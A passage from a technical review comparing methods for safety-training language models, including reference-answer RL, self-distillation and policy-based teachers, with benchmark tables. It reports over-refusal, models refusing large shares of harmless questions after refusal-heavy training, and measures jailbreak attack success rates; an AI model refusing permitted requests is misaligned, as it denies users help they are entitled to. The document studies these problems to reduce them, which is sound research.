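| GRPO | 27.74% | 2.24% | 30.10% | 2.00% | 15.52% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 23.24% | 1.89% | 23.24% | 1.60% | 12.49% |
| Beacon | 3.99% | 0.32% | 2.00% | 1.20% | 1.88% |

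The fairer comparison for Beacon is probably with SFT alone, not with SFT followed by GRPO. SFT alone on *ThinkSafe*'s data reached 4.50%, and adding exploration improved on that by 2.6 percentage points. The two-stage baseline did worse than SFT alone in the same study, so either it used different SFT data or its RL stage undid much of the benefit. Two of the two-stage baseline's rates also don't correspond to a whole number of answers (1.89% of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts is 5.9, and 23.24% of WildJailbreak's 2,000 is 464.8), though they may be averages of several runs.

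Results on the other models were less uniform.

| Model | Average error: before | GRPO | Beacon | Over-refusal: DirectRefusal | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.58% | 24.94% | 1.69% | 32.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.57% | 15.52% | 1.88% | 37.6% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.73% | 24.69% | 16.26% | 43.6% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.10% | 16.12% | 6.27% | 50.0% | 0.4% |

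DirectRefusal made all four models reject between a third and a half of XSTest's safe questions, while Beacon kept over-refusal at or below 1.2%. This is the best evidence that a model can learn from a reference answer on every harmful prompt without refusing everything that resembles a harmful prompt. The average error gives little weight to over-refusal. A model that refused every prompt would have an average error of 25%, lower than that of either DeepSeek model before training.

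Beacon reduced harm much less on the DeepSeek models. On HarmBench, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 30.90% of the time, only slightly less than the 31.89% after plain GRPO. The 8-billion-parameter model gave them 20.93% of the time, slightly more than the 18.77% after GRPO. SFT on *ThinkSafe*'s answers was also much less effective on these two models, so the reference answers may suit them poorly.

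The results for Qwen3-8B don't depend much on the judge. Beacon's average error was 1.88% with Llama-Guard-3 as the judge, 2.10% with GPT-6 and 1.94% with human annotators. Chen and colleagues also report that Beacon had the lowest error at five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

Four automated attacks on 300 of HarmBench's behaviours succeeded 1.33% of the time on average against Beacon and 11.75% against GRPO. Oddly, GRPO's rate was higher on the ordinary HarmBench test, ranging from 18.77% to 32.56% across the four models. The two tests must differ in their prompts or judging, so their rates aren't comparable.

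### What the reference contributes to Beacon

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with different parts of the method. "Safe rollouts" in the table is the share of safe responses to harmful prompts.

| Parts in use | Safety error | Over-refusal | Safe rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 5.16% | 10.2% | 24.34% |
| Filter, reference | 2.36% | 14.4% | 49.74% |
| Filter, reference, benign KL penalty | 2.04% | 7.8% | 50.32% |
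| Filter, reference, category rewards | 2.25% | 6.6% | 50.34% |
| Filter, category rewards, benign KL penalty | 4.68% | 1.6% | 50.38% |
| Reference, category rewards, benign KL penalty | 5.42% | 1.4% | 50.46% |
| All four | 1.88% | 1.2% | 50.64% |

Adding the reference to filtered GRPO lowered the error but raised over-refusal from 10.2% to 14.4%. This is a mild form of the over-anchoring that SFT on refusals produces, and it appeared even though RL ran at the same time. Either the category rewards or the KL penalty alone removed about half of the over-refusal, and the two together brought it down to 1.2%. The protection against over-refusal therefore comes from how Beacon treats harmless prompts, and exploration doesn't seem to provide it.

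Removing the reference from the full method raised the error from 1.88% to 4.68%. Removing the filter raised it more, to 5.42%, which is surprising because the filter only discards two near-average answers out of eight, and those would have had little effect on the update. If the table is right, the filter matters at least as much as the reference, and neither the theory of all-unsafe groups nor Chen and colleagues' other experiments explain why.

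The error column is also inconsistent. Chen and colleagues call it the average safety error, and the last row matches the average over all four tests. But the second row's 2.36% can't be that average, because over-refusal of 14.4% alone would contribute 3.6 points. If that row covers only the three tests of harm, its average over all four would be 5.37%. On the same reading, the first row would be 6.42%, so the reference would have improved the overall figure by about one point instead of nearly three. The full method averages 2.10% on the three harm tests, so the fair comparison for removing the reference would be 2.10% against 4.68%. The reference still helps on this reading, but the effect sizes in the table are unreliable.

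The last column also weakens the explanation. Chen and colleagues credit the reference answer with raising safe rollouts from 24.34% to 49.74%, but the version with no reference, which had the category rewards and the KL penalty instead, reached 50.38%. Something else can evidently make safe rollouts more common, perhaps a reward that ignores helpfulness on harmful prompts.

Chen and colleagues tried having the filter keep 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of rollouts and chose 75%, but they never varied λ. Beacon therefore shows that one mixture of imitation and exploration works well on some models, but not how results change with the strength of imitation or whether λ = 1 is near the best value. Their measures would also miss some drawbacks of a large λ, because a model that gave only R to harmful prompts and answered harmless ones normally would get a perfect score.

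### A reference used only after failure

The clearest test of a gate comes from mathematics. *Group Contrastive Policy Optimization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GCPO, a method that uses a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1, called the golden answer, only when all 16 of the model's own attempts at a problem are wrong. GCPO then replaces one failed attempt with the golden answer, which gets a reward of 1, while the other 15 attempts get 0. After normalisation, the golden answer has an advantage of √15, or about +3.9, and each failure has about −0.26. If any attempt succeeds, GCPO leaves out the golden answer and uses ordinary RL.

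On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GCPO averaged 47.6% over ten tests, compared with 36.8% for GRPO and 44.7% for DAPO, a refined version of GRPO whose settings GCPO shares. On an 8-billion-parameter model, its lead over DAPO shrank to 0.7 points (67.0% against 66.3%). Wu and colleagues suggest that the smaller model gained more because it more often failed completely, which opens the gate.

They also removed the gate and used the golden answer for every problem. Accuracy on four tests fell by 3.3 to 9.7 points compared with GCPO.

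| Test, 1.5B model | Before training | Golden answer always | Only after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17.81% | 9.90% | 19.58% |
| AIME 2025 | 19.21% | 20.36% | 23.68% |
| OlympiadBench | 36.37% | 38.45% | 46.67% |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 10.90% | 9.80% | 18.70% |

On two of the tests, always using the golden answer left the model worse than before training. These particular solutions may have caused part of the damage, since plain SFT on them also lowered the ten-test average from 38.9% to 29.2%. References that suited the model better might do less harm when the gate is always open. But the golden answer was still essential as a positive example. When Wu and colleagues kept the gate but gave the golden answer the same negative weight as the failures, accuracy fell on all four tests.

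This result is about reasoning, and a gate would be harder to use in safety training. A program can check a mathematical answer almost perfectly, but a safety scorer may accept a blank reply or a blanket refusal. The gate would then close even though the model had never produced anything like H for that prompt. A developer could require an answer that is both safe and helpful, but the scorer's quality would still determine when the reference is removed.

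The gate also can't correct RL's tendency to favour whichever safe answer is already most common, so the rewards could still drive out H even though the gate would stop the reference from doing so.

### References that fade as the model improves

A gate is either open or closed. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, let the influence of an outside answer decline gradually. Their method, LUFFY, puts one correct solution from DeepSeek-R1 into a group with seven of the model's own attempts and compares all eight. They don't divide by the standard deviation, so if k of the model's attempts succeed, the advantage of the outside solution is

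1 − (k + 1)/8 = (7 − k)/8.

It is 0.875 when the model fails every time, 0.5 when it succeeds three times, and zero when it always succeeds. Each problem has its own schedule, so the developer doesn't need to set one.

One of their comparisons used the constant combined objective, which is RL on seven attempts plus an SFT loss on one outside solution. The table gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on six mathematics tests and on three tests of other subjects.

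| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 45.5% | 57.3% |
| SFT alone | 44.1% | 47.5% |
| RL with a constant SFT loss | 40.1% | 46.0% |
| SFT, then RL | 48.2% | 44.8% |
| LUFFY | 50.1% | 57.8% |

Adding the SFT loss to RL gave lower mathematics scores than either method alone. SFT followed by RL did well in mathematics but scored more than 12 points lower than RL alone on other subjects. LUFFY avoided that drop, although it beat RL alone on those subjects by only half a point. It helped most where the model was unlikely to succeed on its own. On a hard set of problems, the rewards of Llama 3.1 8B fell to zero under ordinary RL but rose steadily with LUFFY. Similarly, a model that almost never refuses harmful requests is unlikely to produce a safe response on its own.

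Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, varied the weight directly, which Chen and colleagues didn't do. Their method, CHORD, minimises

(1 − μ) × RL loss + μ × SFT loss.

SFT followed by RL is the special case in which μ drops from 1 to 0 in a single step. Constant values of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 all led to lower rewards than a schedule that lowered μ smoothly from 0.9 to 0.05. The two larger values led to lower rewards than RL alone, and 0.02 was not much better than leaving the outside answers out.

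On the AMC mathematics competition, the schedule scored 60.8%, compared with 58.4% for the best version of SFT followed by RL and 52.1% for RL alone. On tasks that require software tools, the three methods scored almost the same, at 77.6%, 77.2% and 77.1%. Outside answers probably help less when the model can already find good ones by itself.

Gradually lowering the weight on the teacher's solutions didn't stop the model from copying their style too closely. The model's solutions averaged 659 tokens before training, while the teacher's averaged 6,132. After training with the schedule, the model's averaged 6,081, so it had almost completely adopted the teacher's long-winded style. RL alone produced solutions averaging 1,423 tokens. In safety training, a model could similarly keep using a stock refusal or standard warning from the reference answer long after the weight on that answer had fallen.

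Zhang, Xie and colleagues also tried a weight that responds to success, as LUFFY's does:

μ = max(0, τ − average reward).

With the threshold τ at 0.5, the model scored 78.1% on the tool tasks, slightly above the fixed schedule. With τ at 0.7, it scored 75.6%, below RL alone. A threshold that is too high keeps the SFT loss on when the model is already doing well, which brings back the problem of a constant weight. Safety developers would have to set this threshold for a scorer whose ratings have no natural scale, and might easily set it too high.

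When the researchers took the outside answers from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct instead of DeepSeek-R1, the score with the fixed schedule rose from 77.6% to 78.1%. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is a weaker teacher, but it writes more like the model in training. The increase is small, but one would normally expect a weaker teacher to lower the score.

### Which parts of a reference to copy

The methods also differ in how strongly they reinforce individual tokens. SFT most strongly reinforces the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. LUFFY multiplies this reinforcement by the token's probability, a standard correction for text that another model wrote. In this form, training mostly reinforced tokens that were already likely, and the model's entropy collapsed.

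Yan and colleagues therefore replaced the probability p in the objective with p/(p + 0.1), which restores some weight to unlikely tokens. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) reproduced LUFFY and also chose 0.1 after trying 0.01 and 0.2. A second version of CHORD multiplies the SFT push by p(1 − p), which favours tokens with probabilities near 0.5. The table shows the resulting pushes before any overall weight or advantage is applied.

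| Probability of the token | SFT | LUFFY, uncorrected | LUFFY | CHORD, token weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.069 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

With token weights, CHORD needed only a constant μ of 0.1. It scored 62.5% on AMC and 78.5% on the tool tasks, and its mathematical solutions averaged 2,444 tokens, much shorter than the teacher's. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, it scored 56.2%, compared with 43.3% for the schedule without token weights. A constant weight can therefore work, and it did the most damage when it applied equally to every token of a text that the model would never have written.

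The two studies seem to disagree about unlikely tokens, probably because they differ in how strongly they push on them. LUFFY gives these tokens extra weight, while Zhang, Xie and colleagues found that doing so made training unstable and cut the AMC score to 34.4%, compared with 55.0% for RL alone in the same setting. Their failed version pushed almost at full strength on a token with a probability of 0.001, whereas LUFFY's push on such a token is about 0.01.

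For safety, the choice of method could determine whether a model learns to refuse at all. If a model nearly always complies, the first word of a refusal may have a probability of only 0.01. SFT pushes that word about 100 times as hard as CHORD's token weights do, and about 12 times as hard as LUFFY does. Token weights that preserve the existing habits of a model that is good at math might also preserve an unsafe model's habit of complying. Neither study tested this. The closest evidence is from an experiment by Zhang, Xie and colleagues, who trained on medical questions whose answers no program can check and found that both versions of CHORD earned higher rewards than RL alone.

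### Weights that follow the risk of a prompt

A weight can also depend on how dangerous a training example is. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, start with a model that is already safe and try to preserve its safety while someone fine-tunes it on other data. They minimise

(1 − β) × SFT loss + β × KL penalty,

where β rises with a risk score between 0 and 1. The score comes either from another language model that judges the answers or from a simple classifier that reads the network's internal state before it writes anything. On harmless examples the model mostly learns the new text, and on risky ones it mostly stays where it was.

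After ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples, attack success was about 97% for all five models. With the risk-based weight, it was between 1.7% and 9.1%, close to the rates before fine-tuning. With a fixed constraint on the loss, it was between 4.3% and 14.0%. Adapting the weight to each example reduced attack success modestly more than the fixed constraint did for four models and made no difference for the fifth.

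Goel and colleagues apply the KL penalty most strongly to harmful material, whereas Beacon adds its extra penalty on benign prompts. This difference makes sense because Goel and colleagues start with models that already refuse harmful requests, while Beacon starts with models that often don't.

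## Safe answers produced by the model itself

Reference answers seem to do the most harm when the model would never have written them, so one remedy is to have the model write its own. Many models that comply with a harmful request will refuse it if an added instruction tells them to. These models can already produce a safe answer, and training only has to make it their default.

Developers can do this in two ways. They can save the safe answers the model writes under such an instruction and use them as reference answers for SFT. Or they can let the model answer without the instruction and compare its probabilities, token by token, with those of a copy that has the instruction in its prompt. This method, *on-policy self-distillation*, needs no finished reference answer.

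### Filtering the model's own answers

In *ThinkSafe*, a frozen copy of the model answers harmful prompts under an instruction to refuse, and a safety classifier discards the answers that are still unsafe. The model then trains on the remaining answers with SFT, with the instruction removed from the prompts. It also trains on answers to harmless prompts, which are generated without the instruction.

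The theory behind this starts from filtering alone. Suppose a developer wants a policy q that gives only safe answers but stays as close as possible to the original policy π, as measured by KL(q ‖ π). The best choice is to delete the unsafe answers and rescale the others:

q(y | x) = π(y | x) / P(safe | x) for every safe answer y.

For the request to find a former partner's address, this gives a probability of 0.5 to the short refusal (R) and 0.25 each to the refusal with reasons (E) and safe partial help (H), at a distance of −ln 0.8 = 0.22. SFT on many filtered answers per prompt would therefore preserve the original proportions of R, E and H, which SFT on a single reference answer can't do.

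The instruction to refuse distorts this target. If the instructed copy gave R with probability 0.9 and E with 0.1, the distance would be 0.66 and the references would no longer include H. But without the instruction, filtering takes many attempts on the prompts that matter most. A model that answers a prompt safely 1% of the time needs 100 attempts on average to produce one safe reference. *ThinkSafe* proves a limit on the distortion and gives a condition under which the model's own answers are still closer to the target than a teacher's.

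The same approach can correct an agent, a model that carries out tasks through a series of tool calls. Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, collect tasks on which an agent did something unsafe, refused unnecessarily or failed to finish. Their method, FATE, gives the same model the task, its failed attempt and feedback from a verifier, then samples several repairs. The verifier scores each repair on whether it is secure, completes the task, avoids over-refusal and uses tools validly. If the task runs in a simulated environment, the verifier resets the environment, carries out the repair and inspects the result. This is a stronger test than having a classifier rate a text.

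FATE drops repairs that score too low on any of the last three measures, so a blanket refusal can't pass as a repair of a legitimate task. It also drops a repair if another scores at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. FATE trains the model on the remaining repairs with SFT, then uses RL with a reward built from the same four scores, and repeats the cycle with the model's new failures.

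The table shows results for Qwen3-8B after two cycles. The first two columns cover legitimate tasks under attack, and the last two cover harmful requests.

| Training | Attack success | Tasks completed | Harmful requests carried out | Valid refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% | 15.6% |
| FATE without checking the repairs | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| SFT, then RL for safety alone | 55.2% | 28.6% | 14.1% | 70.3% |
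| FATE | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% | 81.2% |

Without the check on repairs, the model carried out more than twice as many harmful requests, so its own corrections are unreliable references. A model trained with RL for safety alone came close to FATE on attack success but completed far fewer tasks. More than half of the attacks still succeeded against FATE. Yin and colleagues claim a 33.5% reduction in attack success compared with strong baselines, but that figure is the relative drop from the untrained model. Their strongest baseline, which restricts the agent's tools, already had an attack success rate of 55.2%.

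### Target probabilities for each token

SFT on self-written answers is still off-policy, because the texts come from the instructed copy and stay the same as the model changes. On-policy self-distillation uses the model's current rollouts instead. The model in training is the *student*, and the copy with extra instructions c is the *teacher*. For each rollout y, a common form of the loss is

L = Σₜ KL(p_T(· | c, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_S(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

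where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token. At each position, the KL distance is the sum of p_T(v) × ln[p_T(v)/p_S(v)] over all possible tokens v. The teacher writes nothing. It only supplies target probabilities for continuing the student's text.

In the four-answer example, suppose "Sorry" opens R and E, "Although" opens H, and "Sure" opens the unsafe answer (U). The push on each token's score is the teacher's probability minus the student's. The table compares SFT on R with two possible teachers.

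| First word | Student | Teacher that may offer safe help | Push | Teacher that must refuse | Push | Push from SFT on R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 | 0.97 | +0.37 | +0.40 |
| "Although" | 0.20 | 0.33 | +0.13 | 0.01 | −0.19 | −0.20 |
| "Sure" | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.02 | −0.18 | −0.20 |

The loss at this token is 0.17 for the first teacher and 0.39 for the second. The first teacher raises the probability of H and lowers that of U. The second teacher has almost the same effect as SFT on a stock refusal, so self-distillation can still produce over-anchoring if the instructions allow only one kind of answer.

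Self-distillation differs from SFT more clearly later in the text. Its gradient is zero where the student's predictions match the teacher's, whereas SFT keeps raising the probability of the reference token toward 1. Self-distillation should therefore disturb unrelated abilities less. And if a rollout opens with "Sure", the teacher supplies targets for the words that follow, which trains the student to abandon a harmful answer partway through.

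### Choosing the teacher's instructions

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, apply this method to reasoning models and call it OPSA. They instruct the teacher to give only a brief refusal to harmful prompts, without offering "a safer or educational version", and not to refuse harmless ones.

Self-distillation helps only if the instructions change the teacher's behaviour. Fu and colleagues therefore measure the *teacher flip rate*, the share of harmful prompts that the model answers unsafely without an instruction and safely with one. Measuring it requires no training. They had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate instructions, then trained three models with a weak, a medium and a strong one. The table gives results for the three instructions in that order, averaged over several mixtures of training prompts.

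| Model | Flip rate | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Refusal of disguised harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11% → 71% → 78% | 73.0% → 11.4% → 5.1% | 0.3% → 24.8% → 23.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19% → 58% → 66% | 41.9% → 15.9% → 9.3% | 0.0% → 8.8% → 19.0% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 9% → 35% → 54% | 75.8% → 40.1% → 34.7% | 4.1% → 16.6% → 16.5% |

A higher flip rate went with fewer harmful answers in every model. Fu and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation, although with only three points this would happen by chance one time in six. They also state that over-refusal didn't rise with the flip rate, but it did in their figures. This isn't surprising, because an instruction that makes the model refuse everything gets as high a flip rate as one that makes it judge each request well.

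### Comparing OPSA with fixed references

In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with SFT on two sets of reference answers, using prompts from the same collection of 40,000. They took one set from SafeChain, written by a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, and produced the other by following the ThinkSafe method. The safety score in the table is 100 minus the average of three harmful response rates and two over-refusal rates. The reasoning score is the average of five tests.

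| Model | Safety: SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA | Reasoning: SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71.00 | 82.69 | 88.18 | 39.05 | 44.32 | 47.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.18 | 89.85 | 92.90 | 66.31 | 67.78 | 72.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.29 | 96.08 | 96.38 | 84.26 | 83.31 | 86.58 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 68.34 | 69.23 | 78.08 | 59.80 | 57.61 | 60.94 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 78.90 | 90.80 | 93.12 | 69.52 | 71.06 | 71.76 |

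References written by the model itself gave better safety scores than those from the outside teacher on all five models, and OPSA scored higher than both. OPSA's largest gains over ThinkSafe were 8.85 points on R1-Distill-1.5B and 5.49 on Qwen3-0.6B, but its gain on Qwen3-8B was only 0.30. When Fu and colleagues used a tenth of the data, OPSA still beat ThinkSafe on the two smallest models.

On Qwen3-0.6B, most of the gain came from refusing fewer disguised harmless prompts. The refusal rate on these prompts fell from 24.4% with ThinkSafe to 7.6% with OPSA, which accounts for 3.4 of the 5.49 points. On Qwen3-1.7B, the same rate rose from 7.6% to 20.8%, but a large drop in harmful answers outweighed the increase.

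Fu and colleagues attribute the improvement to training on the model's own rollouts. But OPSA also gives the student target probabilities for all possible tokens at each step, whereas SFT gives it a single correct token. OPSA's teacher is also instructed not to refuse harmless prompts. ThinkSafe's model gets no such instruction when it answers harmless prompts, so the instruction alone could explain some of OPSA's lower over-refusal. Distilling the same teacher on fixed texts would help separate the effect of the rollouts from these other effects.

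The direction of the KL distance also affects safety and over-refusal. Weighting the loss by the teacher's probabilities penalises a student for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, while weighting it by the student's probabilities penalises tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. OPSA gives both directions equal weight. On Qwen3-0.6B, using only the teacher-weighted direction reduced the average harmful response rate from 15.4% to 11.8% but raised over-refusal from 6.4% to 10.3%.

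Fu and colleagues also measured the KL distance between the teacher and the untrained Qwen3-0.6B at each token, using 500 of Qwen's responses to harmful prompts. The distance was largest in the first ten tokens and declined after the thirtieth. It was high at words that begin to comply, such as "Sure" and "Here", and at formatting marks that start a document. The updates are therefore strongest near where a response begins to comply, which is consistent with earlier findings that refusal depends on the first few tokens. OPSA later reduced the distance at these positions more than ThinkSafe did, but this is weaker evidence because OPSA trains the model to reduce that distance.

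Across five models and four kinds of attack, attacks had a lower average success rate with OPSA than with ThinkSafe in 13 of 20 comparisons. The clearest improvement was on an attack that targets the opening of an answer, where the success rate on R1-Distill-1.5B was 3.6% with OPSA, compared with 14.3% with ThinkSafe. OPSA did worse against the PAIR attack on three of the five models, including Qwen3-8B, where the success rate was 12.8%, compared with 8.6% with ThinkSafe.

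### Where the teacher is reliable

A teacher that refuses well at the start of an answer may fail to recover once the student has written most of a harmful one. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, measure this with the *teacher rescue rate*. The student writes a given number of tokens, the teacher continues the answer while following its safety instructions, and a judge checks whether the whole answer is safe. Early in training, the rescue rate fell steeply as the student's text grew longer. The teacher's probabilities late in an answer may therefore guide the student towards finishing the harmful answer.

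Stopping every rollout early isn't ideal either, because when the student continued the teacher's text instead, longer safe openings led to safer continuations. The paper's method, EOPSA, therefore limits rollouts to the longest of three lengths at which the teacher still rescues at least 75% of the answers. In one run, the limit started at 128 tokens and rose to 1,024 after 50 of 200 steps. With this schedule, Qwen3-1.7B answered safely 86.1% of the time across four tests. That was slightly better than the 85.1% for the best fixed length, 512 tokens, while a fixed length of 1,024 gave 82.8%.

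EOPSA also leaves most of the tokens within that limit out of training. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the KL distance, but 71% of those high-distance tokens had no obvious connection with safety. They included punctuation, task-specific words and positions where both models ranked the same word first but gave it different probabilities. Such differences arise because the extra instructions change the teacher's style as well as its safety. EOPSA trains only where the teacher's most likely word signals a turn towards refusal ("But" instead of "The"), a change of intent ("check" instead of "make") or a risk ("illegal"). A language model compiles lists of these words in advance for each model family.

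The method uses about 2% of the tokens, or 7.4 per rollout for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of the improvement came from the token filter, which alone raised the share of safe answers from 83.5% with ordinary self-distillation to 89.2%. Adding the length schedule raised it to 91.2%.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on the division between relevant and irrelevant tokens. Training only on function words and punctuation raised the share of safe answers from 54.4% to 75.6%. Training only on turns towards refusal gave 78.0%, slightly less than training on positions where both models preferred the same word (79.3%). Training only on words that signal a change of intent worked much better, giving 89.3% with an average of fewer than one token per rollout. The teacher's safety preferences probably affect many ordinary words too, since a refusal needs a different sentence structure as well as different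 content.

The next table compares these methods. Over-refusal is the average for XSTest and OKTest.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B: safe answers | Over-refusal | R1-Distill-7B: safe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 54.4% | 0.2% | 45.2% | 1.4% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 88.3% | 22.8% | 92.0% | 29.2% |
| GRPO | 83.7% | 13.4% | 85.4% | 8.2% |
| ThinkSafe | 79.5% | 2.6% | 70.4% | 4.2% |
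| OPSA | 88.7% | 10.6% | 93.4% | 12.6% |
| EOPSA | 91.2% | 6.2% | 96.1% | 14.6% |

Liu and colleagues found that EOPSA gave the safest models, but ThinkSafe had the lowest over-refusal. Fu and colleagues had found less over-refusal with OPSA than with ThinkSafe on four of five models. The choice of harmless prompts probably explains most of the disagreement, because OPSA's advantage in Fu and colleagues' study came from disguised harmless prompts, which Liu and colleagues didn't test. On XSTest alone, Fu and colleagues also found slightly more over-refusal with OPSA than with ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

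GRPO was safer than ThinkSafe on both of these models and on Qwen3-4B, but *ThinkSafe* reports that its own method was safer on Qwen3-0.6B. Each of the three studies ranks its own method at or near the top, and none establishes a general ranking.

### A written policy as the guide

The teacher's instructions can also be a full written policy, which is useful when a developer has new rules but no examples of answers that follow them. In *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a stronger language model reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it. Only the teacher has the policy in its prompt, and self-distillation transfers the teacher's behaviour to the student.

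PolicyAlign keeps only the requests on which the policy matters most. For each one, it compares the student's own answer with the teacher's:

score = average log-probability of the student's answer − average log-probability of the teacher's answer.

Both averages are per token and use the student's probabilities. A high score means that, on average, the student assigns much higher probability to the tokens of its own answer than to those of the answer written under the policy.

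The harmful response rate in the next table is the average over four tests, two of which include attacks. The other columns give the share of XSTest's safe questions that the model answered fully.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B: harmful | XSTest answered | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 19.3% | 92.0% | 31.5% | 94.4% |
| Policy in the prompt, no training | 8.2% | 68.8% | 19.3% | 85.2% |
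| SFT on safe answers | 5.6% | 73.2% | 8.0% | 81.6% |
| GRPO with a policy-based reward | 5.6% | 79.4% | 7.5% | 82.0% |
| PolicyAlign | 4.7% | 90.0% | 7.0% | 88.8% |

PolicyAlign improved safety only slightly more than SFT or GRPO but caused much less over-refusal, even though its training requests are all harmful. Such data made many other models refuse harmless questions. A teacher with a detailed policy can respond differently to different violations, so the student probably learns more than just to refuse.

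In finance, the share of safe requests that the model answered fell from 99.9% to 85.6% with SFT but only to 99.3% with PolicyAlign. On one financial test, the average harmfulness of answers to unsafe requests fell from 4.3 to 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Much of PolicyAlign's success comes from how it selects requests. Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 25.9% of WildJailbreak's prompts when trained on randomly chosen requests, compared with 12.4% when trained on selected ones and 13.7% after SFT. Self-distillation alone therefore didn't beat SFT on this test. Wu and colleagues don't make clear whether their SFT baseline used the selected requests, and the baseline's training answers came from the stronger model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of on-policy training.

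### How much to tell the teacher

Giving a teacher model more information doesn't necessarily make it a better teacher. In *CriPO*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions using a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for judging an answer. One version used self-distillation alone, with the full rubric in the teacher's prompt. The table gives rubric scores for Qwen3-4B. The "own tests" come from the same collections as the training questions, and the other three tests measure transfer to new collections.

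| Training | Medicine, own test | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med | Science, own test | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 55.8 | 65.7 | 68.4 | 69.2 | 62.1 |
| Self-distillation, full rubric | 56.6 | 55.8 | 58.5 | 71.1 | 58.5 |
| GRPO | 60.0 | 69.8 | 69.9 | 76.0 | 70.0 |
| CriPO | 63.5 | 72.6 | 73.9 | 78.6 | 73.6 |

The full rubric helped slightly on the familiar tests but lowered every transfer score, by almost ten points on the two medical ones. Xia and colleagues mention that the teacher's extra information can leak into the student, which is one known problem with this kind of training. The student may learn to write as if it had a rubric that it won't have when it is used.

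CriPO uses GRPO for most of the training. When every rollout in a group fails a particular criterion, the teacher receives only the unmet criteria and the group's best rollout. It then supplies targets for revising that rollout. The student learns from the roughly one-third of tokens where these targets differ most from its own probabilities.

CriPO also addresses a flaw in combining several criteria into one reward. Suppose four rollouts earn 6, 4, 4 and 3 points, and only the two with 4 points meet a certain criterion. Their GRPO advantages are −0.23 each, so training discourages the only answers that met it. CriPO instructs a second teacher to remove the behaviour that meets the criterion. The tokens to which this teacher assigns a low probability are likely to express that behaviour, so CriPO cancels their penalty or turns it into a small reward. In safety training, this could protect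 a useful offer of help in an answer that scored badly for other reasons.

CriPO had the best average score, but not necessarily because its teacher received less information. It also differed from the full-rubric version by adding a reward from GRPO, selecting tokens and correcting advantages. A rubric for one medical question may contain facts that the student can't infer from the prompt, whereas the general rules in a safety policy can apply to every harmful request. PolicyAlign's success with a whole policy is therefore compatible with the full rubric's poor transfer.

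### What a model can't teach itself

Self-distillation can only transfer behaviour that the instructions bring out. If the teacher answers a prompt as unsafely as the student, their probabilities are almost the same and the training updates are close to zero. With ThinkSafe, the classifier rejects every answer to such a prompt, so there is no reference to learn from. Both cases are similar to a GRPO group in which every answer is unsafe. The instructions make safe answers more common, so fewer prompts have this problem, but these are likely to be the hardest.

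*ThinkSafe* and Fu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A base model without safety training may have too little safety knowledge for the instructions to work, and in other models later training may have overwritten that knowledge. R1-Distill-1.5B seems to be an example. The strongest instruction flipped only 54% of harmful prompts, and even after full OPSA training the model answered 47.3% of StrongREJECT's prompts harmfully, compared with 19.0% for the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The low flip rate may not be the only reason for this gap, because R1-Distill-1.5B was also less safe at the start.

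Xia and colleagues measured this more directly by giving the teacher the exact criteria that the student had missed, sampling four answers and keeping the best. These answers met between 43% and 64% of those criteria, depending on the model and subject, so a model that is told what a good answer needs can still fail to write one.

The limit is stricter for individual prompts than for averages. With Qwen2.5-7B, PolicyAlign's student gave far fewer harmful answers than the original model did with the policy in its prompt. This can happen because training on requests the teacher handles well also affects answers to similar requests, and because PolicyAlign's teacher is a moving average of the student, so it improves as the student does.

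A teacher can also have a high flip rate without being good at judging which requests are harmful. OPSA's instruction states that the prompt is harmful, so the teacher only has to follow an instruction to refuse. The people who labelled the training prompts have already made the harder decision about whether each one is harmful. If they label a request for a former partner's address "harmful", the teacher refuses both a stalker and a parent with legal papers, and if they label it "harmless", the teacher helps both. Neither label teaches the student to offer H. A written policy leaves more of the decision to the teacher, but the result then depends on whether the model can apply the policy to a difficult case.

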